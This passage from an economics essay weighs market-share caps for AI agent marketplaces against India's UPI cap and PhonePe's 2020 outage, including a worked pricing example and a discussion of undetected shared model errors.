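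Deposits are an alternative that needs no identity checks. A marketplace could follow the model of CIP-0050 and let each owner take on $100 of work for every dollar deposited. Splitting a deposit across more accounts would not raise the total. But the richest owner could still take on the most work, so the rule would not keep a wealthy owner below any particular share.

A cap on owners does not protect against flaws in a shared supplier, which affect even the smallest owners who rent from it. PhonePe failed in this way in 2020, when the fault lay with the bank behind the app. A cap on suppliers would address this problem, but it would make some owners use a model they consider worse.

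### Higher prices and weaker incentives

If 45% of clients want the best agent and the cap is 30%, a third of those clients have to use another. How much they lose depends on how good the alternatives are. UPI apps all move the same money between the same bank accounts, so a user refused by one loses little, but a client who needs difficult code written could lose much more.

A cap can also raise prices, even if the agents are equally good and nobody colludes. Suppose 100 clients will each pay up to $10 for a job that costs $1 in computing. Four agents compete, and none may serve more than 30 clients. If three of them undercut the fourth, they can serve only 90 clients between them. The fourth can charge the remaining ten clients $10 each and make a $90 profit. It would make the same profit by serving 30 clients at $4 each, so it has no reason to charge less than $4. The same is true of the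 other three, so the price stays well above the $1 it would approach without a cap. A fifth agent restores competition, because the other four can then serve everyone and an agent that charges $10 gets no clients.

A cap also weakens the leader's incentive to improve. An owner at the limit can't win more clients with a better agent, although it can still charge more for better work or use the improvement to defend its share. Owners below the limit have more to gain from improving, since the leader has to leave them some clients. The net effect on quality could be positive or negative, and India's experience doesn't show which because NPCI never enforced the cap.

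### Where one failure would spread

The case for a cap is strongest when a large participant's failure would stop others from working. Ethereum has an unusually clear danger point at one-third of the stake, which is a natural level for a cap. Most agent markets have no such threshold, so the level of any cap would be partly arbitrary.

PhonePe's co-founder Rahul Chari calls systemic risk "a solved engineering problem" because UPI apps are interchangeable and a user can open another if one fails. PhonePe has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is a good one for failures that people notice. NPCI also requires large apps to connect through more than one bank, which addresses what went wrong in 2020 more directly than the cap does. Similarly, a company whose agents pay its staff could keep a second agent ready on another supplier's model.

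A backup is much less useful when nobody notices the failure. If a popular model slightly misjudges which suppliers are reliable, its agents could place bad orders for months without anyone seeing a reason to switch. A 30% cap on each model provider would limit such a mistake to 30% of orders, provided that rival models did not share the flaw.
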